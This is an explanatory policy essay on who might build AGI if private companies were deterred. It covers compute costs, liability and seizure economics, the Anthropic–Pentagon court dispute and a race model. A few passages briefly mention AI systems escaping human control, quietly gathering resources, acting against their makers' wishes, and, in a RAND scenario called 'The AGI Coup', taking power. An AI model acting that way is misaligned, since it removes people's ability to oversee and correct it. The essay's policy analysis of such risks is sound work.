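# Who would build AGI if private companies were deterred: unauthorised companies, governments acting without a crisis, and rival states

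## Who builds advanced AI now, and who might if companies were deterred

A handful of private companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. Customers and investors fund their efforts, and the investors expect AGI, or the steps towards it, to earn a great deal.

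That expectation could weaken if courts held developers liable for harm, a legislature banned the work, a state threatened to seize the results, or the business earned too little. A company might then carry on without permission, a government might start its own AGI project without a crisis forcing it to, or a rival country might build AGI with state backing. It is also possible that nobody would build it. All of this is hypothetical, and in December 2026 the private incentives to build AGI are strong.

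### What building at the frontier takes

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, using the test batteries that psychologists give to people, and counts a score of 100% as AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which leaves more room to argue that existing systems already qualify. The choice of definition matters fairly little to the question of who builds AGI, as long as the AI it describes is powerful enough for governments to care about.

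Frontier AI is easier to define. It means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. As others build more capable systems, a developer that doesn't improve its own will no longer have frontier AI.

For most organisations, the main barrier to building frontier AI is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to the overview in *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, and demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Some of the ranges are wide (Google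 DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), but they do not change the order of magnitude.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, so a newcomer would need over $70 billion to build the same amount at that price. OpenAI did not pay that sum itself, because both it and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Renting spreads the cost, but it leaves the developer dependent on a provider that may not want an unlicensed customer. Renting is also expensive. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

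The price of a model's final training run, which people usually quote as the model's cost, leaves out most of what a company spends on computing to develop it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two amounts at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and less than a tenth of it went on the final runs of released models. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Companies at the frontier spend this money to find out what works, and a follower could in principle skip much of it by reading publications, training on a leading model's outputs or just knowing that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu call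 the evidence inconclusive. The question matters for anyone who might replace today's leaders, because catching up with a frontier that has stopped moving may be far cheaper than advancing it.

Experts are the other scarce input, and high pay does not reliably secure them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that a small group of researchers moves between the leading companies for extraordinary pay, and that employers find them almost as hard to keep as to hire. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the pay. First, one researcher's improvement can reach every user of a model at once, and ChatGPT alone has almost a billion, so a slight edge in quality is worth a lot. Second, hiring more researchers does not make up for a lack of skill, because chips are scarce and a laboratory can run only so many experiments, so it needs people who can sense which are worth running. Any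 successor to today's companies, whether an unauthorised company or a government, would have to recruit some of these people.

### How strong the private incentive is

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 is the clearest single measure of what investors expect. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, sold 980 million shares at $83 each. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the sale raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares; SpaceX had set the previous record, about $75 billion, in June. Anthropic had at first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but demand allowed it to sell more shares at a higher price. By the close of the first day, the shares stood at $97.17 and the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News'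 *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Buyers knew the risks, which Ortutay lists as worries about an AI bubble, growing public hostility to AI and a possible regulatory crackdown by the next Congress. Much the same things could one day weaken the incentive. Anthropic was also unprofitable under standard accounting rules. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, attributes a paper loss of about $80 billion to the rising share price, which forced Anthropic to revalue notes it had issued, and counts a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

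Leases and other deals commit Anthropic to $900 billion of future spending on compute and infrastructure, and $70 billion of that falls due within a year. The flotation covers a little over a year of these commitments, or about 9% of the total. The company therefore has strong reasons to continue while revenue grows and investors believe in it, but it would be affected quickly if they lost confidence.

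### If authorised companies stopped

Suppose that the mood did change, and that companies came to expect a loss, or very little gain, from building AGI. The possibilities then branch like this:

- Do companies that have permission still build AGI?
  - **Yes.** Private development continues, perhaps more slowly or with fewer companies.
  - **No.** Does anyone else build it?
    - **No.** AGI does not arrive, at least for as long as everyone holds back.
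    - **Yes.** Who?
      - a company without permission
      - the home government
      - a rival state

The tree is a simplification. Two of the last three branches could happen at once, and companies might cut back gradually rather than all stop. But it does show that what deters companies also affects which branches are possible. If poor returns are the only deterrent, there is no ban or licensing rule to break, so a company that keeps building at a loss is still authorised and belongs on the first branch.

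If companies were deterred, AGI would go unbuilt only if governments at home and abroad also held back. They might do so by agreement, out of fear of one another, or because the work proved too hard or too expensive.

The term "rogue development" covers only companies that develop AI without a legally required licence or in breach of a ban. It is unrelated to "rogue AI", which means an AI system that escapes human control. A system could escape human control whether or not its developer had permission to build it.

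A wake-up event is a visible shock, such as an accident, an attack or a rival's breakthrough, that makes a government treat AGI as urgent. Similarly, a town council may ignore complaints about a dangerous crossing for years, then install traffic lights a month after somebody is hurt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "warning shots" and give as examples a small-scale disaster, an AI system that slowly gathers resources on its own, and one that tries and fails to do something its makers did not want. After a shock, a government might start a crash programme to build AGI, or it might shut the laboratories. A government that starts building AGI without such a shock is a harder and less familiar case.

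A state project here means an AGI effort that a government directs and funds, whoever owns the laboratory. Directing it means deciding what the laboratory works on and who may use the result. A government can direct a programme carried out by private contractors it does not own, as the United States did with the Apollo Moon landings. It can also hold a large stake in a company, and collect a share of the profit, but leave the decisions to the managers. Soft nationalisation, in which a government gradually gains control over companies that stay private, can lead to a state project. China also steers private firms without fully owning them, through funding, procurement and party channels.

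A government effort on Apollo's scale could probably fund one leading AI laboratory, but it could not replace the industry. Barnett and Scher put peak spending on both Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, at about half a percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). US GDP is now somewhat above $30 trillion, so half a percent is around $150 billion a year. That is about three times the $50 billion or so that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, but a fraction of total AI capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year.

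### Two published sets of scenarios

Others have already described possible futures for AGI, though to answer different questions. Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them on 26 experts and former policymakers, and ended with eight. They chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, so the eight are not necessarily equally likely. The scenarios differ in whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely, and in whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or does not arrive because development halts.

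If several actors are in the race, the good outcome for Washington is that a coalition of democracies stays ahead, and the bad outcome is a "Cold War 2" in which China draws level. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and small states. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident leads to a treaty that restricts development. Two scenarios have a single leader. In "The New '90s", the US government controls development in close partnership with American companies, and in "Authoritarian Advantage", China pulls ahead because AGI suits centralised rule. In "The AGI Coup", the AI systems themselves take power. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that it is falling behind for good, and a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan, turns into war.

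Barnett and Scher sort four scenarios by how governments respond. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects the present course of AI to end in human extinction and wants a worldwide halt. "Off Switch and Halt" is the scenario in which that halt happens. In "US National Project", the US government races to build AI far beyond human ability and to control its development everywhere. "Light-Touch" is roughly the present arrangement, in which chief executives and boards, rather than officials, are in charge. In "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers hold each other back by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk that humans lose control of AI as high in the national project and Light-Touch, medium under the threat of sabotage and low under the halt. These ratings are their judgement, and people who think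 AI is easier to control would rate the scenarios differently.

Set against the branches of the tree, the two sets cover different ground:

| Who builds | Pavel and colleagues | Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|
| A company without permission | No scenario | Research questions only |
| The home government, without a crisis | The New '90s | US National Project |
| A rival state, in the lead | Authoritarian Advantage; in part, Cold War 2 | No scenario; one way for the US project to fail |
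| Nobody | The Corked Bottle (in name) and Mushroom Cloud Computing | Off Switch and Halt |

The main gap in these sources is the unauthorised company. The Wild Frontier comes closest to covering this case, since it has many reckless developers, but it has hardly any working rules for them to break. The Corked Bottle has a treaty, but the violators are governments rather than companies, as the United States and China both keep funding AGI despite it. Barnett and Scher leave three questions for other researchers: how large the risk of secret projects is, how a government could prohibit projects that refuse to comply, and how far rogue actors could scale up chip production during a halt.

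Both sets are more useful on governments that act without a crisis. In The New '90s, US officials take control without a disaster to prompt them, because AI proves better at finding security holes than at closing them, which makes wide release look dangerous. Barnett and Scher describe a project that can grow in steps, from help with security and money for data centres to a partnership with companies and perhaps full nationalisation. They note that some of the early steps have already happened. But in both accounts, the companies are still doing well when the government steps in. Likewise, in Authoritarian Advantage, China wins by putting AGI to use faster and more widely, while American companies still have reason to compete.

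Neither set sorts its cases by what a company expects to earn. Pavel and colleagues come closest when they discuss their first scenario, the coalition of democracies. That scenario assumes that AGI is profitable, because private firms with commercial motives lead its development in the United States. If AGI brought no commercial benefit, they write, those firms might struggle to raise capital, and the US government would have to invest much more aggressively to keep development going. They do not ask whether the government would make that investment, or who else might step in first.

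## What reduces a company's reason to build AGI

The lack of commercial benefit that Pavel and colleagues mention is only one of several things that could make AGI a bad investment. A company might also expect to pay for accidents, to break the law by continuing, or to see a government take the result. A simple formula puts all of these on one scale. If E is the company's expected gain from trying to build AGI, then

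E = p·s·(1 − x)·V − C − q·L

The letters stand for:

- *p*, the chance that the company succeeds in building AGI
- *s*, the share of AGI's value that the company can keep, which economists call appropriability; the rest goes to customers, suppliers and rivals
- *x*, the chance that a state seizes the company's gains without paying for them
- *V*, the total value that AGI would create for everybody
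- *C*, the cost of the attempt
- *q*, the chance that the AI causes serious harm for which the company has to pay
- *L*, the damages that the company then actually pays

The first four terms are multiplied together because the company earns nothing unless it succeeds, keeps some of the value and escapes seizure. It pays C even if it fails.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has a 10% chance of building AGI, AGI would be worth $5 trillion, and the company could keep 30% of that. Its expected income is 10% of 30% of $5 trillion, or $150 billion. If the attempt costs $100 billion, the expected gain is $50 billion. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the expected gain.

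| Case (illustrative) | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| No seizure and no harm | +$50 billion |
| 40% chance of uncompensated seizure | −$10 billion |
| The company keeps 10% of the value, not 30% | −$50 billion |
| 1% chance of a $10 trillion harm, which the company pays for in full | −$50 billion |
| The same harm, but damages stop at the company's assets of $300 billion | +$47 billion |

The company breaks even if the chance of seizure is one in three, or if it keeps 20% of the value. A more optimistic company is harder to deter. If it put its chance of success at 20%, it would still expect to gain $80 billion with a 40% chance of seizure.

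The formula leaves out investors' aversion to risk. They may dislike a gamble that fails nine times in ten, even when the average result is positive. It also leaves out how its terms affect one another. For example, a state has more reason to seize AGI the more valuable it looks. Finally, the formula assumes that a company loses nothing by not building AGI, although it may fall behind its rivals.

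### Liability, and why bankruptcy limits it

The last two rows of the table differ by $97 billion, although the harm and its probability are the same, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company with $300 billion of assets goes bankrupt when the damages pass $300 billion, and the victims bear the other $9.7 trillion. A 1% chance of disaster therefore costs the company 1% of $300 billion, or $3 billion, which is too little to change its decision.

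The limit would be higher if the company had already built AGI and grown rich from it. It could then also lose its $1.5 trillion share of the value, so a 1% chance of losing everything would cost it an expected $18 billion, still well below the $50 billion it expects to gain.

Lawyers and economists call someone in this position "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. Liability works much better against accidents when the company can pay for the harm. A developer with $300 billion, for example, has a strong reason to avoid a $5 billion claim.

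Some reformers would make developers liable for harm in more cases. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when even the developer doesn't fully understand how its model works. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed strict liability in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Systems that lack one of these properties would face gentler rules, which would give companies a reason to build narrower or less autonomous AI instead.

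Under Aguirre's proposal, liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the whole amount from any responsible party. In the formula, strict liability raises q because more harms lead to a payment, and joint liability can raise L if a richer company shares the responsibility. But neither removes the limit, since no group of companies has $10 trillion to pay.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, suggested a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would impose punitive damages on a company when it causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would still be able to pay. In the example, there is a 1% chance that victims bear $9.7 trillion in losses from a catastrophe, an expected loss of $97 billion. If there were also a 50% chance of a smaller accident that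 revealed the risk, punitive damages of $194 billion for that accident would make the company bear the whole expected loss.

The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, but this charge would be 194 times the compensation if the accident itself did only $1 billion of damage. The idea also depends on a smaller accident happening first.

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for the risk before training a model, and an insurer with its own money at stake would look closely at a developer's safety work. But no insurer could cover a loss of $10 trillion, and some are reluctant to cover AI at all. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. If no insurer sold the required cover, the requirement would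 amount to a ban on training.

Governments can also use insurance law to encourage a risky industry. When private companies hesitated to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act requires operators to hold insurance but limits what they pay after an accident, currently to roughly $16 billion across the industry. A government that wanted AGI could remove most of the deterrent by capping developers' liability in the same way.

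The law has so far moved only slightly towards stricter liability. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defective AI system need not prove negligence. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. But the European Commission dropped a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would allow people to sue AI developers under federal rules for defective products.

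In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is a large sum for a copyright case, but it is less than 2% of what the company raised when it went public a year later. A frontier developer can pay claims of this size and carry on, though they could ruin a small developer.

### Fines, licences and bans

Most AI laws in force rely on fines and disclosure, and their penalties are small compared with the sums in the example. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a company would have to commit at least 50,000 violations to lose the $50 billion gain. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The European Union's AI Act goes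 further, allowing it to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Companies may still obey these laws for other reasons, such as protecting their reputation or avoiding stricter rules.

A licensing system would require a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill close to this in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would forbid developers to release advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. At the minimum, the fines would take about 137 years to reach $50 billion. Such a law would deter companies mainly through the power to block sales, because a company that can't sell its model earns nothing from it.

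Licensing can weaken or strengthen the incentive. It raises C, because applications, tests and delays cost money, but it also keeps out competitors that can't meet the requirements. Licensed companies may then keep a larger share of the value. In the example, a licence that added $20 billion to the cost and raised the company's share from 30% to 35% would increase the expected gain from $50 billion to $55 billion.

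Bans would be the strictest measure, but they are still only proposals. Aguirre would forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, or more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one, and would enforce the limits with controls built into the chips. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, signed it. A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily cover AGI, but companies might find AGI less attractive if they could not legally go on to build superintelligence.

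A ban with real enforcement would mainly reduce a company's chance of success. Cloud providers would probably refuse to serve an illegal project, and many researchers would leave rather than risk prosecution. The company would also find it hard to sell the resulting AGI openly. Such a ban could make AGI a poor investment even if the fines were modest.

### Copying and price competition

A company can also lose its reason to build AGI without any action by a court or government, if it expects others to end up with most of the value. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Customers received nearly all the rest through lower prices. If the company in the example kept 2.2% of the value of AGI, its expected income would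 be $11 billion, and it would lose $89 billion on average.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over the whole economy, and some inventors keep much more. A company keeps more when its invention is hard to copy, or when it controls something else that customers need. The shortage of chips and skilled researchers protects AI developers from imitators, but the developers have to share their income with chip suppliers and cloud companies.

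AI models are fairly easy to imitate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. DeepSeek let anyone download it and charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price. OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique known as distillation. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day as investors questioned whether so much expensive hardware was necessary.

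Prices have also fallen very quickly without any single shock of this kind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A developer therefore has little time to earn back the cost of a model before a cheaper one can do the same work.

Investors have nevertheless continued to fund frontier development, partly because customers will pay extra for the best model available, even when last year's best is almost free. So s depends largely on how long a lead lasts. AGI might lengthen leads, because the first company to have it could use it to speed up its own research, or shorten them, if rivals could use a stolen or imitated AGI to catch up.

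Unlike the other deterrents, low appropriability leaves V unchanged. A company that expected to keep 2.2% of $5 trillion would give up, but a government that cared about the benefit to the whole country might still think $100 billion was a good price for AGI.

### Seizure, and milder forms of control

Uncompensated seizure is unlikely in the United States under present law. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Compensation makes seizure much less of a deterrent. If the owners in the example got back half of what they lost, a 40% chance of seizure would still leave them with an expected gain of $20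 billion.

But investors can't be sure that compensation would reflect what AGI was worth, and protection varies by country. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, in which people around the world could buy shares in the companies that build AGI, depends on investors believing that governments will respect their property.

A government can also reduce a company's gains without seizing the company. It might decide who can buy the product and on what terms, punish the company for refusing, or ask for a block of shares. These measures lower s rather than raise x, and they are easier than seizure. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in 2026 is the best-documented case so far.

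### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The disagreement was about what the military could do with Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

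In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But in a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the same "any lawful use" term to be included in all of the department's AI contracts.

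Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier could have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

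These threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help industry supply the Korean War. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have since turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy. President Biden had already used the Act's information-gathering powers to require AI developers to report on their training and safety tests. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I instead, which contains powers of compulsion.

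While the ultimatum was still in effect, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Title I of the act clearly allows the government to make a company that already sells a product serve the government before its other customers. The Pentagon uses this power routinely.

Title I also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The wording is very broad, but presidents have seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War, and the courts have hardly tested it. Government agencies have argued that they can make a company supply something it does not normally make. Rozenshtein doubts this, because Congress did not say so clearly and the Supreme Court has become suspicious of agencies that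 find large powers in vague laws. The Act's regulations also let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

Much therefore depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that the model was the same and only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it didn't offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, but that the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

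An order to retrain Claude to remove restraints that Anthropic had built in would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Training a model may also involve editorial choices that the First Amendment protects as free speech, though that argument is unsettled. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request, although the FBI was relying on an older and weaker law.

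The same reasoning applies if companies stopped working towards AGI. An order to resume would demand something that the company did not make and that nobody had yet built. The government's one textual argument would be that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. But it would have a much weaker case than if it asked for priority access to an existing model, and even a valid order could not make the researchers stay.

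The threat can work without a court approving it. A company that disobeys an order under the Act risks criminal penalties, so it would probably have to comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief. That risk may be enough to make it agree in private. By the time of the ultimatum, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

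The Act was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended it again. The government was still using at least part of it in October, when President Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Title III provides subsidies, so the announcement is little evidence of the status of the powers in Title I.

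### The blacklisting and the lawsuits

In the end, the government excluded Anthropic rather than compelling it. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

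Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, could have damaged Anthropic far more than the loss of a $200 million contract. Anthropic's cloud providers also work for the US military, so if they had followed it to the letter, Anthropic might have been unable to train or run its models. In the formula, this would have reduced p as well as s.

The law Hegseth cited in his formal letter, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is much narrower. Congress wrote it to protect military computer systems from foreign sabotage. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems if an adversary might use the supplier's products to sabotage or subvert such a system. It doesn't extend to other government agencies or let the secretary tell contractors whom they may deal with in their other business. He must also find that no milder measure would be enough, and notify Congress.

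Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had acted under two laws. In California, it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under § 3252. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Judge Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour.

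The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under § 3252. The government based its claim of a risk on a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. Judge Lin also pointed out that the official who wrote the memorandum, Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei two days later to say they were "very close" to a deal. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

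The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth had made a separate determination under one of its sections, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Challenges to that determination go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic did much worse there, and in April the judges refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the risk that judges would interfere with how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

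When the court heard the case in May, the three judges disagreed about how much evidence the government needed. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao worried that the model was unpredictable and a "black box". Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no sign of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to do work the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

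The evidence that persuaded Judge Lin does not fully address this fear. Anthropic can't change a model the military has already installed, but it decides how to train the next one. The Pentagon can test each new model before using it, and Judge Lin found no explanation of why such tests would be inadequate. Katsas and Rao were more willing to accept the Pentagon's judgement of the danger. Their approach gives the government more room to act against any AI company it no longer trusts, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

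The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but the California decision blocks the government-wide order and the wider boycott by contractors. Neither decision is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

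### Did the dispute put investors off?

Anthropic was worth $380 billion on the day the ultimatum expired, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). After its first day of trading in November, it was worth about $1.75 trillion, or 4.6 times as much. The dispute did not stop investors from paying for more AI development.

A lot else changed in those nine months, so it would be wrong to conclude that such threats don't deter anyone. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures within four weeks, so investors never saw what a full boycott would have done. The government cited the rise in Anthropic's valuation as a sign that the company had suffered no lasting harm. Judge Lin replied that the rise reflected her order, which had restored the situation that existed before the dispute.

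Anthropic's business had also changed. It announced its Mythos model in April, and parts of the government began using the model or preparing to, even as government lawyers defended the blacklisting. The company generated cash in the first half of the year, and demand for shares in AI companies was generally strong. The two valuations are also not quite comparable, because $380 billion was a private valuation and $1.75 trillion was a stock market price. Anthropic might have been worth even more without the dispute, but there is no way to observe that value.

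The timing does offer some evidence about the narrower measure. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in September, eight weeks before the flotation, so investors knew that the military could exclude Claude. They evidently thought Anthropic could do well without that customer, but they might have judged a seizure, or the loss of its cloud providers, differently.

The government was also trying to deter Anthropic from limiting how the military used Claude, and it wanted the company to keep developing the model. A company that fears the same treatment can protect itself by accepting the Pentagon's terms, as several of Anthropic's competitors reportedly did, and keep building AI. Such pressure would discourage AGI development only if the terms became so burdensome that the company or its employees would rather stop than accept them.

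## Why some companies would go on when the expected return is poor

The expected-gain formula assumes that a company loses nothing by staying out. But a company that already sells AI could lose much of its business if a rival built AGI first. It has to compare building AGI with a rival building it first, because it can't ensure that nobody does.

The earlier company, which expects to lose $10 billion by building AGI because of a 40% chance of seizure, might still build it to protect its existing business. Suppose that business is worth $50 billion and a rival's AGI would destroy it unless the company made its own attempt. If the company thinks a rival has a 60% chance of succeeding, staying out has an expected cost of $30 billion, so building is the better choice. It would stay out only if it put that chance below 20%. A law that also deterred its rivals might lower its estimate that far,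 whereas a threat against this company alone would have to triple its expected loss from building.

### A catastrophe that everybody shares

The pressure to build is greater if a failed AGI would hurt competitors as badly as its developer. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race of this kind between two players. They are governments, such as those of the United States and China, but Tan expects the main result to hold for more players, including companies. The player that deploys AGI first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

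Leader = (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

Follower = S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

The letters stand for:

- *V*, the value of a safe AGI
- *S*, the follower's share of that value, which is close to zero if the winner takes all
- *π*, the chance that the AGI is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research
- *D*, the cost of a catastrophe to each player
- *I*, the leader's investment

A player deploys first if leading is better than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)·D, is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the winner takes all, leading is better whenever π·V is greater than I.

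Suppose a safe AGI is worth $5 trillion, AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion, and the investment is $100 billion. The leader expects to lose $2.6 trillion and the follower $5 trillion, so each player would rather lead. If the catastrophe cost each player $20 trillion instead, both would expect to lose another $5 trillion, and leading would still be better by $2.4 trillion.

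In this example, the players start racing once a safe AGI is worth more than $200 billion (I divided by π). But deploying it has a positive expected value for the leader only if it is worth more than $10.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because the players race there even though they expect a loss. A costlier catastrophe makes the region larger. If D were $20 trillion, the top would rise to $20.2 trillion and the bottom would not change. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on the model and shows that when the winner takes all, the region exists as long as there is any expected damage.

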